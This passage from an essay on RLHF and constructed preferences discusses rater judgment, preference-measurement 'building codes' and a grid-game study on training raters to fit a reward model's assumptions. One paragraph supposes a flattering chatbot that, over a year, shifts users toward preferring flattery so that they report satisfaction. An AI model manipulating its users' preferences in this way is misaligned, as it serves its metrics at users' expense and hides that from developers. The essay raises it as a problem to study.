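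A standard can also give an answer that isn't a ranking. According to the paper, when a choice is hard, a good assistant doesn't pretend to know which option is better and leaves the decision to the person it is helping. The chatbot could give the legal facts and offer to make the letter to the landlord friendlier. Giving each reply a single score could also reward this behavior, but only if the developer included such replies among the options and raters recognized what was good about them.

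According to the paper, reward models are still reasonable for narrow tasks in which people readily weigh one value against another, such as correctness and length in a solution to a math problem. For broader tasks, one option is to train a separate model for each value and vary the weights with the context. The developer then has to choose the weights openly instead of letting a mixture of forms set them by accident.

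Asking a chatbot's users instead of paid raters doesn't avoid the problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people also construct preferences through their interactions with AI systems. If users talked to a flattering chatbot for a year and came to prefer flattery, they would say in a survey at the end that they were satisfied. A developer who looked only at expressed preferences couldn't tell a chatbot that had served its users from one that had changed what they wanted.

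### A building code for preferences

If asking a question helps to create the answer, one response is to ask it as well as possible. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic discuss surveys that ask what people would pay to protect things without a market price, such as a clean lake. People often have strong feelings about lakes but haven't converted those feelings into dollars. Gregory and colleagues therefore want survey designers to work as architects who build a "defensible expression of value" rather than as archaeologists who uncover one.

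In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) extend the comparison by proposing a building code for measuring preferences, like the codes architects have to follow. It lists common faults in how people construct preferences and gives guidelines for avoiding them. They add that the code should depend on whether the aim is design or prediction.

A developer who wants to design a good chatbot could have the rater judge accuracy and warmth separately, tell her how the user will rely on the reply, show her both versions of the form, and let her reconsider if her answers conflict. Her final choice would be easier to defend than a quick click. But it might be a worse prediction of what users will like, because most users read a reply once and don't compare it with anything.

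*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports an attempt to put the code into practice. People learn to think about their preferences deliberately and in numbers, practice on a familiar decision, and then move to the real one. The researchers wanted to prevent the prominence effect, the tendency Slovic found in 1975 to give the most important attribute extra weight when choosing. Two managers of oyster habitats tried the procedure, and their weights seemed free of the effect. A trial with two people can't show that the procedure works in general, and training a large group of raters this way would be expensive.

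It is harder to say what makes one way of constructing a preference better than another. In *Making Better Decisions*, Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein discuss how the methods doctors use to measure patients' preferences can change what patients report. When strong clinical evidence favors one treatment for most people, they recommend a well-chosen default, which takes effect unless the patient decides otherwise. They also recommend environments that help patients construct their preferences. The clinical evidence gives the designer of a default a target other than the patient's eventual answer, but no comparable evidence shows how warm a reply about a boiler should be.

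A code can at least rule out badly constructed preferences. A rater's choice is hard to defend if she overlooked the legal error in B, if a different list order would reverse it, or if she rejects it after seeing her answers side by side. If several preferences pass all these checks, the developer has to choose among them for some other reason, and should say that it did.

### Teaching people to fit the model

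Developers could also change how people answer so that the answers fit the formula. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests this idea with a game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. The vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned these rules and then compared short clips of the vehicle's path.

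Which clip is better depends on whether raters count points or judge decisions. In one clip, the vehicle might make three moves away from the goal and pick up a coin, for a total of −2. In another, it might make three moves toward the goal, for a total of −3. The first clip earns more points even though the second shows better decisions. A learning algorithm designed for raters who count points will produce the wrong result if they are judging decisions.

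The researchers tried to close this gap in three ways. Changing the wording of the question had the small effects described earlier. Showing people each clip's total points had a clear effect, as did showing them how far the clip fell short of the best possible play, with about 40 people in each group. Training people to calculate one of these numbers also had a clear effect, with ten people in each group. But when people had to apply the training to a new game, only those who had learned to count points changed their answers significantly. The other calculation was harder and may have tired people out.

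People trained to count points gave answers that matched the assumed formula more closely, but the algorithm learned a worse reward function from those answers than from untrained people's answers. A developer who checked only how well the formula fit would have considered the training a success. The researchers attribute the worse result to a known difficulty in recovering the game's rules from point totals alone.

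The researchers say they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. That is plausible here because they had taught everyone the rules. The value of a coin was fixed before the first comparison, so the algorithm could be right or wrong about it. In that sense, the training helped the researchers measure something that already existed.

Nobody has taught the boiler rater how much weight to give tact. If she already has a fixed weight for it, training her to apply that weight consistently would improve the measurement, much as a calculator helps someone work out 17 × 24. If she doesn't, training her to concentrate on accuracy would give her one. Her answers would become more consistent and the Bradley-Terry model would fit them better, but the preference it recovered would have come from the training.

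As with Plott's hypothesis, a developer could test whether training creates raters' preferences by giving similar groups different kinds of practice. The developer could train one group with examples of accuracy and another with examples of warmth, without telling either group which quality matters more. If each group keeps favoring the quality it practiced with, the training created at least part of the preference that the reward model learns.
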